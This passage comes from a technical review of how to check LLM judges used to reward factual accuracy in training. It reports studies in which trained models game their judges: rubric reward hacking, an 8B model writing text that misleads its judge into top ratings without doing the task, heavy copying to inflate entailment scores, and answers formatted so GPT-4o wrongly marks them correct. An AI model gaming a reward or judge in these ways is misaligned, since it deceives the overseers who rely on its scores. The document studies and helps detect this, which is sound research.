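Among other judges tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 19%. All five judges in that comparison had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. Adding deliberately bad responses to the main test raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without making it any better at telling similar responses apart.

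Landesberg trained no models, and the main reference scores only approximate quality. The same pattern also appeared in a smaller test on mathematics answers that were objectively right or wrong. The pattern matters for validating a factuality judge used in training, because DPO pairs and GRPO groups both consist of responses to a single prompt. A correlation pooled over famous and obscure subjects could come largely from the judge distinguishing easy subjects from hard ones.

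Asking the judge to compare two responses directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61% in one test, but did not help in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget. The direct comparisons were right 66% of the time when the reference scores were close and 94% when they were far apart. This supports Chen and colleagues' decision to train only on pairs with clearly different precision. However, choosing pairs with the widest difference in judge scores also favours pairs in which the judge made a large mistake.

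### From exact truth to human labels

The error-rate formula holds for factuality as it does for mathematics, but annotators, who also make errors, now have to estimate the true share $p$. If they accept a fixed share $s_h$ of true claims and $f_h$ of false ones, they measure a gain of $(s_h - f_h)\Delta p$, which is smaller than the true gain. A judge with steadier labels than the annotators could therefore show a larger gain than they do without having been exploited.

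If error rates are fixed, annotator error can explain the example of a 14-point judge gain against a 5-point human gain only if the true gain is at least 14 points. Then $s_h - f_h$ is at most 5/14, or 0.36, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most 68%, where guessing gives 50%. The 73% agreement between human raters in Gehrmann's study implies an accuracy of about 84% each, if two raters err independently and are equally accurate on true and false claims. A measured gain of 5 points would then mean a true gain of about 7.4, about half the judge's 14.

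This correction fails if training changes the annotators' error rates as well as the judge's. If a model learns to write more plausible falsehoods, annotators may miss more of them, and then the judge's score and the human score rise together and the gap between them gives no sign of a problem. Gao and colleagues make a related point about their own gold labels, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Annotators who look up each claim are harder to fool this way than those who go by how a text reads.

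Factual writing also leaves the model more freedom than a mathematics problem does. Wang's models had to answer the question they were given, while a model writing a biography chooses which claims to make. It can leave out everything uncertain, and the formula correctly counts this as a gain in truthfulness, even when the result says as little as the two-claim reply about Marta Velden.

Factuality judges can look things up, which gives them an advantage over most of the judges in these experiments. Wang's judges had only the solution and their own ability to check it. A judge with the right encyclopedia entry is closer to having the answer key, at least for subjects the encyclopedia covers. None of the three training experiments included a judge that retrieves evidence, so they don't show how much protection retrieval gives.

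## Re-scoring with judges from other model families

The quickest way to check a score gain is to score the same outputs again with a different judge. The developer saves the responses the model wrote to the same prompts before and after training, scores both sets with a held-out judge, and compares the gain with the one measured by the training judge. This takes computing time but no annotators, and several teams have done some version of it. Chen and colleagues used separate judges for training and evaluation, and Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the gains from FactTune.

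Training against a judge rewards a model for false claims that the judge accepts. A second judge with different weaknesses should reject many of those claims, so its scores should rise less than the first judge's. How well this check works depends on how much the two judges' weaknesses differ, which is hard to tell from their names.

### Comparing gains rather than levels

Two judges seldom give the same text the same score, because one is usually stricter than the other. In the earlier example, the share of claims that were true rose from 60% to 65%, and the training judge's score rose from 62 to 76. If a held-out judge accepts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, both before and after training, its scores for the same two sets of responses are 52 and 55.5. The 10-point difference between the judges before training only reflects how strict each one is, so it is more useful to compare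 the training judge's gain of 14 points with the held-out judge's gain of 3.5.

Gains need an adjustment too, because some judges separate true claims from false ones better than others do. When its error rates stay fixed, a judge's gain is (s − f)Δp, so two judges that training has not exploited should show gains in the ratio

$$\frac{G_{\text{held-out}}}{G_{\text{training}}} = \frac{s_{\text{held-out}} - f_{\text{held-out}}}{s_{\text{training}} - f_{\text{training}}}.$$

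In the example, both differences start at 0.7, so the gains should have been equal. The 10.5-point shortfall came entirely from the training judge's higher false-acceptance rate.

A held-out judge could raise a false alarm if it separates true claims from false ones less well than the training judge does. Suppose it accepts 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If the share of true claims really rose by 20 points, the training judge would show a gain of 14 points and the held-out judge a gain of 6, even though training had exploited neither. A developer needs some labelled text from before training to tell whether the held-out judge's smaller gain comes from this weaker discrimination or from exploitation of the training judge.

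### One training judge against a panel of three

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) made this comparison throughout training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. One medical criterion, for example, requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The training judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the met criteria's share of the total weight.

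A rubric judge checks whether a response contains the facts it should, while a claim-based judge such as VeriScore looks for evidence for the claims the response makes. Both produce accept-or-reject labels, so either one's false-acceptance rate can rise during training.

In each field the team trained one model against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The held-out judges were a panel of GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. The panel received the same answers, rubrics and instructions as the training judge, so any difference in labels came from the judges.

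To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly accepted. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}.$$

The sums run over every criterion for every prompt. Each criterion has weight w. N is 1 if the training judge accepts the criterion at checkpoint t but rejected it at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it at checkpoint t. A made-up rubric for the biography of Marta Velden illustrates the calculation.

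| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous → current | Panel members accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives her birthplace | 2 | No → yes | 3 |
| Names her medal and its year | 3 | No → yes | 1 |
| Explains why her work on orchids mattered | 5 | No → yes | 0 |
| Gives the year she died | 2 | Yes → yes | 3 |

The year of death doesn't count, because the training judge had already accepted it. The other three criteria have a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejected the one with a weight of 5, so the exploitation rate is 50%. If two votes out of three were enough to reject, the rate would be 80%.

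The next table gives the results. The third column shows the share of all criteria for the untrained model's answers that the training judge accepted but a majority of the panel rejected.

| Training judge | Field | Wrongly accepted before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
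| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rates are far higher than the error rates before training, even at the first measurement. A likely reason is that the labels of newly accepted criteria have just changed, and a judge's stray mistakes are common among such criteria. The increase in exploitation rates over time is therefore more informative than their absolute level.

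The share can rise simply because genuine improvements run out while the number of mistakes stays the same, but the scores show that more than this happened. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then levelled off and ended at 0.360 at step 450. The training judge's score was still at or near its highest when the run ended. The panel therefore confirmed a real improvement of about 11 points, but nearly all of it had come by the middle of the run, and the later gains appeared only in the training judge's score.

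The problem also occurred with larger models. When the team repeated the medical run with Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave the larger models higher scores.

### How far to trust the panel

A second benchmark supports the panel's results. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade checkpoints from every fiftieth training step on 1,000 of them. The model trained against the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The team reports this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but its published scores give 19%. The model trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. On this benchmark too, training against the weak judge improved the model, but stopping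 at step 200 would have improved it more.

The team also compared the judges with medical and science experts, who had labelled about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's performance on passes and on fails.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
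| Panel, unanimous rejection | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so there is little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree. The panel rejected 15 to 28% of the new acceptances under the strong judge, but some of those acceptances may have been correct. The evidence of exploitation is stronger for the weak judge, because it matched the experts less well and the HealthBench results are consistent with the panel's.

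The experts had labelled GPT-4 models' answers to other prompts with other rubrics. Nobody labelled the trained Qwen models' answers, so nobody re-validated the panel on them. The panel also wasn't fully independent of the training judges, because OpenAI developed both of them as well as GPT-5.4, a panel member. If GPT-5.4 made the same mistake as the training judge and accepted a criterion that the other two panel members rejected, the unanimity rule would leave that case out of the exploitation rate. If anything, the overlap makes the reported rates too low. The team trained one model in each setting, so it couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

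GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of 53,447 wrong acceptances, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into types. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated. In most of the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific fact. These proportions hardly changed over training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that rubric judging has general weaknesses, but both judges are OpenAI models, so it could also be specific to that model family.

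### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Running three frontier models on every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that uses only the model in training. This measure, which they call the self-internalization gap, compares how the model writes with and without access to the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the team put the rubric into the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each prompt. Then they calculated how probable the model found each answer with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is

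$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\,\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\,\big],$$

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability, averaged over the tokens (word pieces) in the answer. If ℓ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, which means that a typical token is about 26% less probable when the model can't see the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the model writes unprompted much as it would if somebody had told it the criteria.

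Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing midway through the run, around when the panel's score levelled off. A developer could have stopped training there without running the panel.

The measure needs a list of facts that each answer should contain, which limits its use for factuality, because a reward based on claim precision has no such list to put into the instructions. The gap also measures only how well the model has learned the rubric, which may not mean that it writes better answers.

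### When every judge applies the same rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested that difference on the medical model trained against the strong judge, the one whose exploitation rate had stayed low. The panel compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. (The counts in the team's own table, which leave out ties, give 86.3% and 82.2%.)

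In the comparison without rubrics, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 3.6% depends on the judge checking that the answer's claims are correct. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, which gave them more chances to include both required facts and wrong ones.

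The fall in factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of the claims was false. The instructions for the 1-to-7 scale tied the rating to the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 3 for three or four errors. An answer that became almost three times as long at the same claim precision would therefore lose points. When the team followed individual prompts through training, better coverage of the required content correlated with the number of incorrect claims (0.20) but hardly at all with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). The panel may have been penalising added detail at unchanged precision, which F1@K would count as progress.

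A held-out judge that answers the same question as the training judge can only reveal mistakes in answering it. If the question is incomplete, every judge that answers it will reward the same false improvement. A claim-based judge has an equivalent risk in the steps around its language model. Suppose a developer replaces the model that compares claims with evidence but keeps the claim extractor and the search results. If training has led the trained model to phrase doubtful statements so that the extractor skips them, the new judge will never receive those statements and will confirm the gain. Replacing the extractor and the evidence source too would make the check more independent.

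### Two gains that held-out judges confirmed

Two studies from 2026 report gains that held or even grew when scored by judges not used in the optimisation. The improvement was probably real in one study but worthless in the other.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) optimised the prompts of a system that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations, without changing the model's weights. A second language model read records of the agent's work, with comments from the judges, and rewrote the prompts. The reward was zero if the answer was wrong. Otherwise it combined scores for whether each cited link existed, whether the source was relevant, whether it supported the claim, and how the citations were numbered. On 500 tasks about topics that the optimiser had never seen, the reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781.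 The score for whether the source supported the claim, which is the part closest to factuality, rose from 0.53 to 0.62 on a subset of 200 tasks.

The agent, the optimiser and the judges were all OpenAI models, so the judges might have favoured text from their own model family. When the team re-scored 12 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. One author also labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' decisions. On the 45 pairs with reported results, the original judge and Claude each agreed with the author 80% of the time on whether the citation supported the claim. In seven of its nine mistakes, the original judge was too lenient.

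Twelve tasks are too few to settle the matter. Lumer and colleagues published no margin of error for them, but the figures for the 500 tasks imply that the change on a single task has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the changes varied as much under Claude, an average over 12 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.09, and a gain of 0.129 would be compatible with no gain. The 48 labels don't settle it either, because the team doesn't state whether the reports came from before or after the optimisation. Labels from both would have shown whether the judge's leniency had changed.

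The new prompts are better evidence that the gain was real. They included rules that would improve citations whoever judged them, such as requiring the agent to attach one citation to each claim and check that the cited page supported it. The optimiser had also copied training answers into the prompts. When the team deleted those answers and kept only the rules, the prompts recovered 57% of the gain on 100 tasks, although this smaller gain was within the margin of error.

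The other study is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale. They used GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge in the medical study, as a stand-in for human preferences. It rated the general quality of about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned small Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its ratings. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. They then used each one as the training judge for three small language models.

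Re-scoring worked as intended with the judges that didn't reason. The training judge's ratings rose to nearly the maximum of 9, while GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of the same outputs eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With the reasoning judges, GPT-OSS-120B's ratings kept rising along with the training judge's. One of the resulting models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% in creative writing on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares two responses. This was higher than the scores of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are much stronger models.

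The writing was not good enough to justify those marks. The team read 100 of the Llama model's outputs and found that in all of them, the model didn't do what the user had asked. It had learned instead to write text that misled the judge into a high rating. Rewriting GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times, including to warn about this pattern, did not fix the problem, though a person would have seen it at once from a single output.

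The two judges that missed the exploitation were less independent than they seemed. The reasoning judge had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its ratings, so both could probably be fooled in many of the same ways. Liu and colleagues tested this directly by training other reasoning judges without showing them GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B's ratings then did expose the exploitation. GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard, comes from the same developer as GPT-OSS-120B. No judge from a third developer scored the outputs in that test, so the study doesn't show whether one would have caught the problem.

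The usual agreement scores did not show when re-scoring would miss the exploitation. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 against GPT-OSS-120B when it had learned from that model's reasoning and 85.1 when it hadn't, but re-scoring with GPT-OSS-120B exposed the exploitation only in the second case. Comparing developers' names would not have revealed the problem either, because the training judge was a Qwen model and the held-out judges were OpenAI models. A developer needs to know whose outputs a judge learned from as well as who released it.

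These judges rated whole responses for general quality and didn't look anything up. A judge that extracts claims and checks each one against a source should be harder to fool with text aimed at the judge, because such text contains few claims that a search could support. But the language model that extracts the claims still reads that text, so the protection isn't complete.

### Why different judges make the same mistakes

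Language models share errors even when nobody has trained one on another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

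The team then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with shared errors. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement on wrong answers. But if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted agreement rose by about 13 points, to 74%, even when they came from different companies. On the second leaderboard, a shared company and a shared architecture each added about 7 points, more than accuracy did.

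A weak held-out judge makes many mistakes of its own, but a strong one from another developer may make the same mistakes as a strong training judge. Shared mistakes can also make a panel of judges much less effective. If three judges each accept 20% of false claims, all three will accept 0.8% of false claims if their errors are independent, but 20% if they err on the same claims.

Models with unrelated names can also be connected. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no public information linking the two.

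In another test, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones. The overrating occurred because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, and it was often larger for models from the judge's own family. The team concluded, much as Godbole and Jia did, that users should check a judge's error rates separately for every model it grades. Their judges could not consult evidence, so the result probably overstates the problem for judges that retrieve documents.

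A judge's preference for models from its own family distorts comparisons between companies more than comparisons over training, because a constant preference cancels out when the gain is calculated. The deep-research study fits this pattern, since its OpenAI judges were more lenient than Claude but measured a smaller gain. The preference distorts the gain only if it grows during training, for instance because the model comes to write more like its judge.

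Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect of shared origins in a more controlled experiment. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model into five reward models with different seeds. On a Reddit summarisation task, the 25 largest reward models looked interchangeable on ordinary validation data, with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

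The differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choice. Based on the team's published average scores, the table shows how much of the gain in the first model's score also showed up in the others' scores.

| Size of reward model | Same initial training | Different initial training |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 94% | 80% |
| 770 million | 92% | 74% |
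| 3 billion | 89% | 76% |

At the largest size, 24% of the gain disappeared when a judge with a different origin re-scored the summaries, compared with 11% for a judge with the same origin. Using only a closely related held-out judge would therefore have hidden more than half of the shortfall. The shares were almost the same when selecting from two summaries instead of 64, as the selection formula predicts for ordinary noise. These shortfalls therefore came mostly from luck in the selection, with little sign of the steeper losses that training can cause.

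Shared fine-tuning data matters too. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained language models with reinforcement learning and evaluated them with both a larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same human preferences as the training judges, and PaLM 2, which had not been trained on them. PaLM 2 revealed more exploitation. A factuality judge from a different developer could likewise miss exploitation if it learned from the same public set of labelled claims as the training judge.

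The team mainly studied ensembles, in which several reward models score each response and the average serves as the reward. Ensembles helped, especially when their members had different initial training, but they helped little on the task closest to this subject, in which a language model summarised news articles and entailment judges provided the reward. The judges scored 87 to 91% on validation data, depending on their size. During training, the summaries quickly became shorter and included fewer numbers, whichever judge or ensemble provided the reward.

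A held-out entailment judge would have confirmed that gain, and might well have been right, because a summary with no figures can't get any wrong. But the model had raised its precision by including less detail, as in the two-claim biography of Marta Velden.

### Reading agreement and disagreement

The opening example shows how much error can go undetected when judges share a weakness. The training judge measures a gain of 14 points, but the true gain is 5. The held-out judge accepts 80% of true claims in every row, but in the second and third rows it also mistakenly accepts some false claims of the kind the model has learned to write.

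| False claims the held-out judge accepts | Its score | Its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 10% | 52 → 55.5 | 3.5 |
| 10% → 25% | 52 → 60.8 | 8.8 |
| 10% → 40% | 52 → 66 | 14 |

In the last row the two judges agree exactly, and both overstate the gain by 9 points. In the middle row the held-out judge's result is a clear warning, but its gain is still nearly twice the true one, so it can't serve as a corrected figure. The held-out gain is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true gain, since it falls below the true 5 points in the first row and exceeds the true gain in the other two.

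If the held-out judge's gain falls short by more than the expected ratio of gains allows, and the samples are large enough, then at least one judge's error rates have changed. It is usually reasonable to suspect the training judge first, because the model was optimised against only that judge. But the held-out judge's error rates can change too. If the trained model paraphrases more, a held-out judge that relies on shared wording will reject more true claims and show too small a gain. Labelling a few dozen of the claims on which the judges disagree may be enough to show which judge has changed.

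When a held-out judge also shows a gain, errors peculiar to the training judge become a less likely explanation for it. How much less likely depends on how the held-out judge was built, what evidence it uses and whether it scores the same narrow quality. Relabelling the claims on which the judges disagree won't reveal a weakness they share, because both judges accept the resulting false claims. Finding these errors requires checking a random sample of the claims on which the judges agree.

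## What developers report from their own training runs

Someone who checks a sample of the claims that every judge accepted may find that the judges were right, and still prefer the answers the model gave before training. In that case, the question given to the judges left out something readers need, such as whether a true statement is relevant to what they asked. This missing criterion differs from a judge error, in which a judge answers its question incorrectly, for example by accepting a false date. Mahmoud and colleagues divided their results in much the same way, into failures of the training judge and limitations of the rubrics.

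In the error-rate formula, a judge error that grows during training is a change in s or f, while a missing criterion shows up as a real rise in p, the share of claims that are true. Annotators who label the same claims will therefore confirm the gain, and the judge-human gap will not change.

Developers have described both kinds in reports on their own training runs. Like case reports in medicine, these describe in detail how a score rose but are poor evidence of how often this happens. Teams may write up a run when they notice something odd, but a score that rises smoothly for the wrong reason gives them nothing to notice, and they have little reason to publish an uneventful run.

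### True claims that don't answer the question

Chen and colleagues give the fullest account. Their VeriScore-based reward adds up precision, detail and relevance. They had Llama 4 write 7,000 fact-seeking questions, used 3,000 of them to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, and used the rest for DPO or GRPO. For the relevance term, they had the untrained model write its own answer to the question and then judge whether the new answer was better, with instructions not to check any facts.

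An answer from an early experiment shows why they wanted that term. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore correctly rewards such an answer for both precision and detail.

The team then trained versions of the model with different weights on detail (λ) and relevance (μ). The table shows averages over six benchmarks of long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model's answer followed the user's instructions better than the untrained model's did.

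| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

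Training with the precision reward alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model more often than not. Adding the detail reward raised both precision and detail, which is surprising because longer answers usually contain more errors. Chen and colleagues found in the answers that the model had added general statements that were correct but less pertinent to the question. F1@K would not have revealed this. Computed from the averages in the table, F1@K ranks this version first for any K up to 40, even though this version has the lowest win rate.

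Adding the relevance reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and reduced the number of supported claims by one per answer, but it raised the win rate by 10.9 points. The number of unsupported claims stayed at about half its original level, so most of the measured gain in precision didn't depend on off-topic answers. Chen and colleagues present the version with the relevance reward as their main result.

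That version has no explicit reward for detail, yet the incentive to write more doesn't quite disappear. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that the precision term divides supported claims by the total plus one. At a precision of 70%, an answer with ten claims earns 7/11, or 0.64, while one with forty claims earns 28/41, or 0.68. (Their own rerun of the method, with about a tenth of the training, did not reproduce the published gains.)

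The DPO model shows even more clearly why helpfulness should be measured separately from precision. Its average precision was 67.8%, only 0.3 points below the main GRPO model's, but its win rate was 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for the GRPO model.

### An 8-billion-parameter model that beats DeepSeek

The averages also hide an odd result on Factory-Hard, a benchmark of difficult, human-verified questions. The main model's precision there rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, the largest gain on any of the six benchmarks, and its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. On the same questions, DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, had a precision of 22.3% and 10.9 supported claims per answer.

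An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to know more obscure facts than one over eighty times its size. It more probably learned to choose claims that are easier to support, though errors by the judge could also have contributed. The main model's win rate fell below 50% only on Factory-Hard, where it was 47.1%.

The team's published sample answer shows what easier claims look like. Asked about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the untrained model invented a figure for annual emergency department visits. The trained model instead wrote that the department is one of the busiest in the city and that the hospital offers a broad range of specialties. Dropping the invented figure is an improvement. But the remark about specialties may tell a reader very little, and VeriScore gives it the same credit as the hospital's founding date.

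*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares VeriScore with a simpler reward that is either granted or withheld for the whole response. It reports that the model trained with VeriScore tended to write more superficial, higher-level descriptions. The comparison favours the paper's own method, and the evidence consists of examples, but the result matches what Chen and colleagues saw. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that adds a general quality score and a length penalty to the factuality score, presumably to prevent similar problems.

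### How independent the checks were

Chen and colleagues knew that a model might learn the quirks of its judge, so they used different versions of VeriScore for training and evaluation. They trained against their own fast version, in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted and verified the claims. They evaluated with the original version, which uses a fine-tuned Mistral model to extract claims and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model to verify them. They offer this as partial evidence that the model had not simply adapted to one VeriScore judge.

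Evaluating with the smaller verifier is only a partial check. If the 70-billion-parameter model tended to misread some type of claim, the smaller verifier might not, and the gain would shrink on evaluation. But both verifiers come from the Llama family, and both versions of VeriScore use the same definition of a verifiable claim, search Google for evidence, and count every supported claim equally. Given the answer about Leon Wildes, both would extract the facts about immigration law, find support for them and return a high score. Both could also find the same web pages repeating a common false claim.

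Using a different metric changes what is measured as well as which models measure it. For example, SAFE's relevance filter might have removed most of the immigration law. But SAFE searches Google too, so it would do less to expose errors in the evidence.

The other precaution was to use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the relevance judge in training and GPT-4o for the reported win rates. This is a better check, since the two models come from different developers and GPT-4o is much stronger. GPT-4o's win rate also exposed the problem with the two rewards that had no relevance term. But a win rate for following instructions can't confirm that the claims are true. The highest win rate, 65.2%, was on LongFact, whose style the training questions partly imitated. Without LongFact, the average falls from 54.4% to 52.3%.

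None of this replaces human labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks human validation. They cite the cost, using FActScore's figure of four dollars per response. At that price, labelling 100 answers from each of two models would cost $800. Their answers contain around 40 claims each, so the actual cost might be several times higher, but the team was also running 32 H100 processors just to serve the training judge.

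Without the missing labels, the size of the gain is unknown. If the evaluation judge's error rates were the same on both models' answers, precision must have risen by at least the reported 23.1 points, because constant error rates can't make a gain look larger than it is. But nobody has measured whether the error rates were the same.

### Copying, and the trouble with patches

Adding a relevance term worked for Chen and colleagues, at least by their own measures. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had less success with fixes in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that an entailment judge, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, classified as supported by those passages.

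A sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to be supported by it. If $s_a$ is the support rate of sentences the model writes itself, $s_c$ the rate for copied ones and ρ the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

In a set of human-labelled answers, 12.2% of self-written sentences were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, raising the copied share from 40% to 70% adds about 3 points to the reward, even if the reliability of each kind of sentence stays the same.

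| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

An empty sentence is one that the judge accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how often the reference answers appear in the text. Plain GRPO nearly maximised the reward with answers of about 14 words, many of them copied. The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With a penalty on copying, the model declined most questions.

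Pham and colleagues eventually gave credit only to sentences that the model had written itself, that were not empty and that were supported. They also compared sentences with one another instead of comparing whole answers. Judges from other model families then found fewer unsupported sentences among those the model wrote itself, and more supported ones per answer. The team had to specify three criteria to get this result, and another task might need a fourth.

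### Wrong answers in a persuasive format

In the next case, the judge was asked an adequate question but gave wrong answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in one of 16 training runs, which combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. In that run, Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA, a set of short-answer questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. Su tracked progress on SimpleQA, another set of short questions that was not used in training. The share of SimpleQA answers judged correct stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. The other 15 runs looked normal.

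SimpleQA was held out, but its judge was not, since GPT-4o graded both sets. Su therefore ran a much cruder test, a string match that looked for the reference answer, or its significant words, in each response. The published percentages for a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training correspond to these counts:

| Model | Judged correct | Judged correct without the reference answer | All responses with the reference answer |
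|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 47 | 40 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 7 | 2 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The affected model gave the reference answer slightly less often than before training. Su writes in the summary that 6.7% of the answers judged correct contained the reference, but the table in the same post shows that 6.7% is the share of all 150 responses. Among the answers judged correct, the share was about 15%. The judge marked 31% of the sample correct, far below the 95% on the training curve, and the post doesn't explain the difference. With either accuracy figure, the judge accepted far more answers than string matching did.

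A string match makes many mistakes. It can reject a correct paraphrase or accept a response that mentions the right name but gives another as its answer. But headings and a confident tone don't affect it, which made it good enough for this check. Measured against the string match, GPT-4o's false-acceptance rate rose from 1 in 138 (under 1%) to 40 in 140 (29%).

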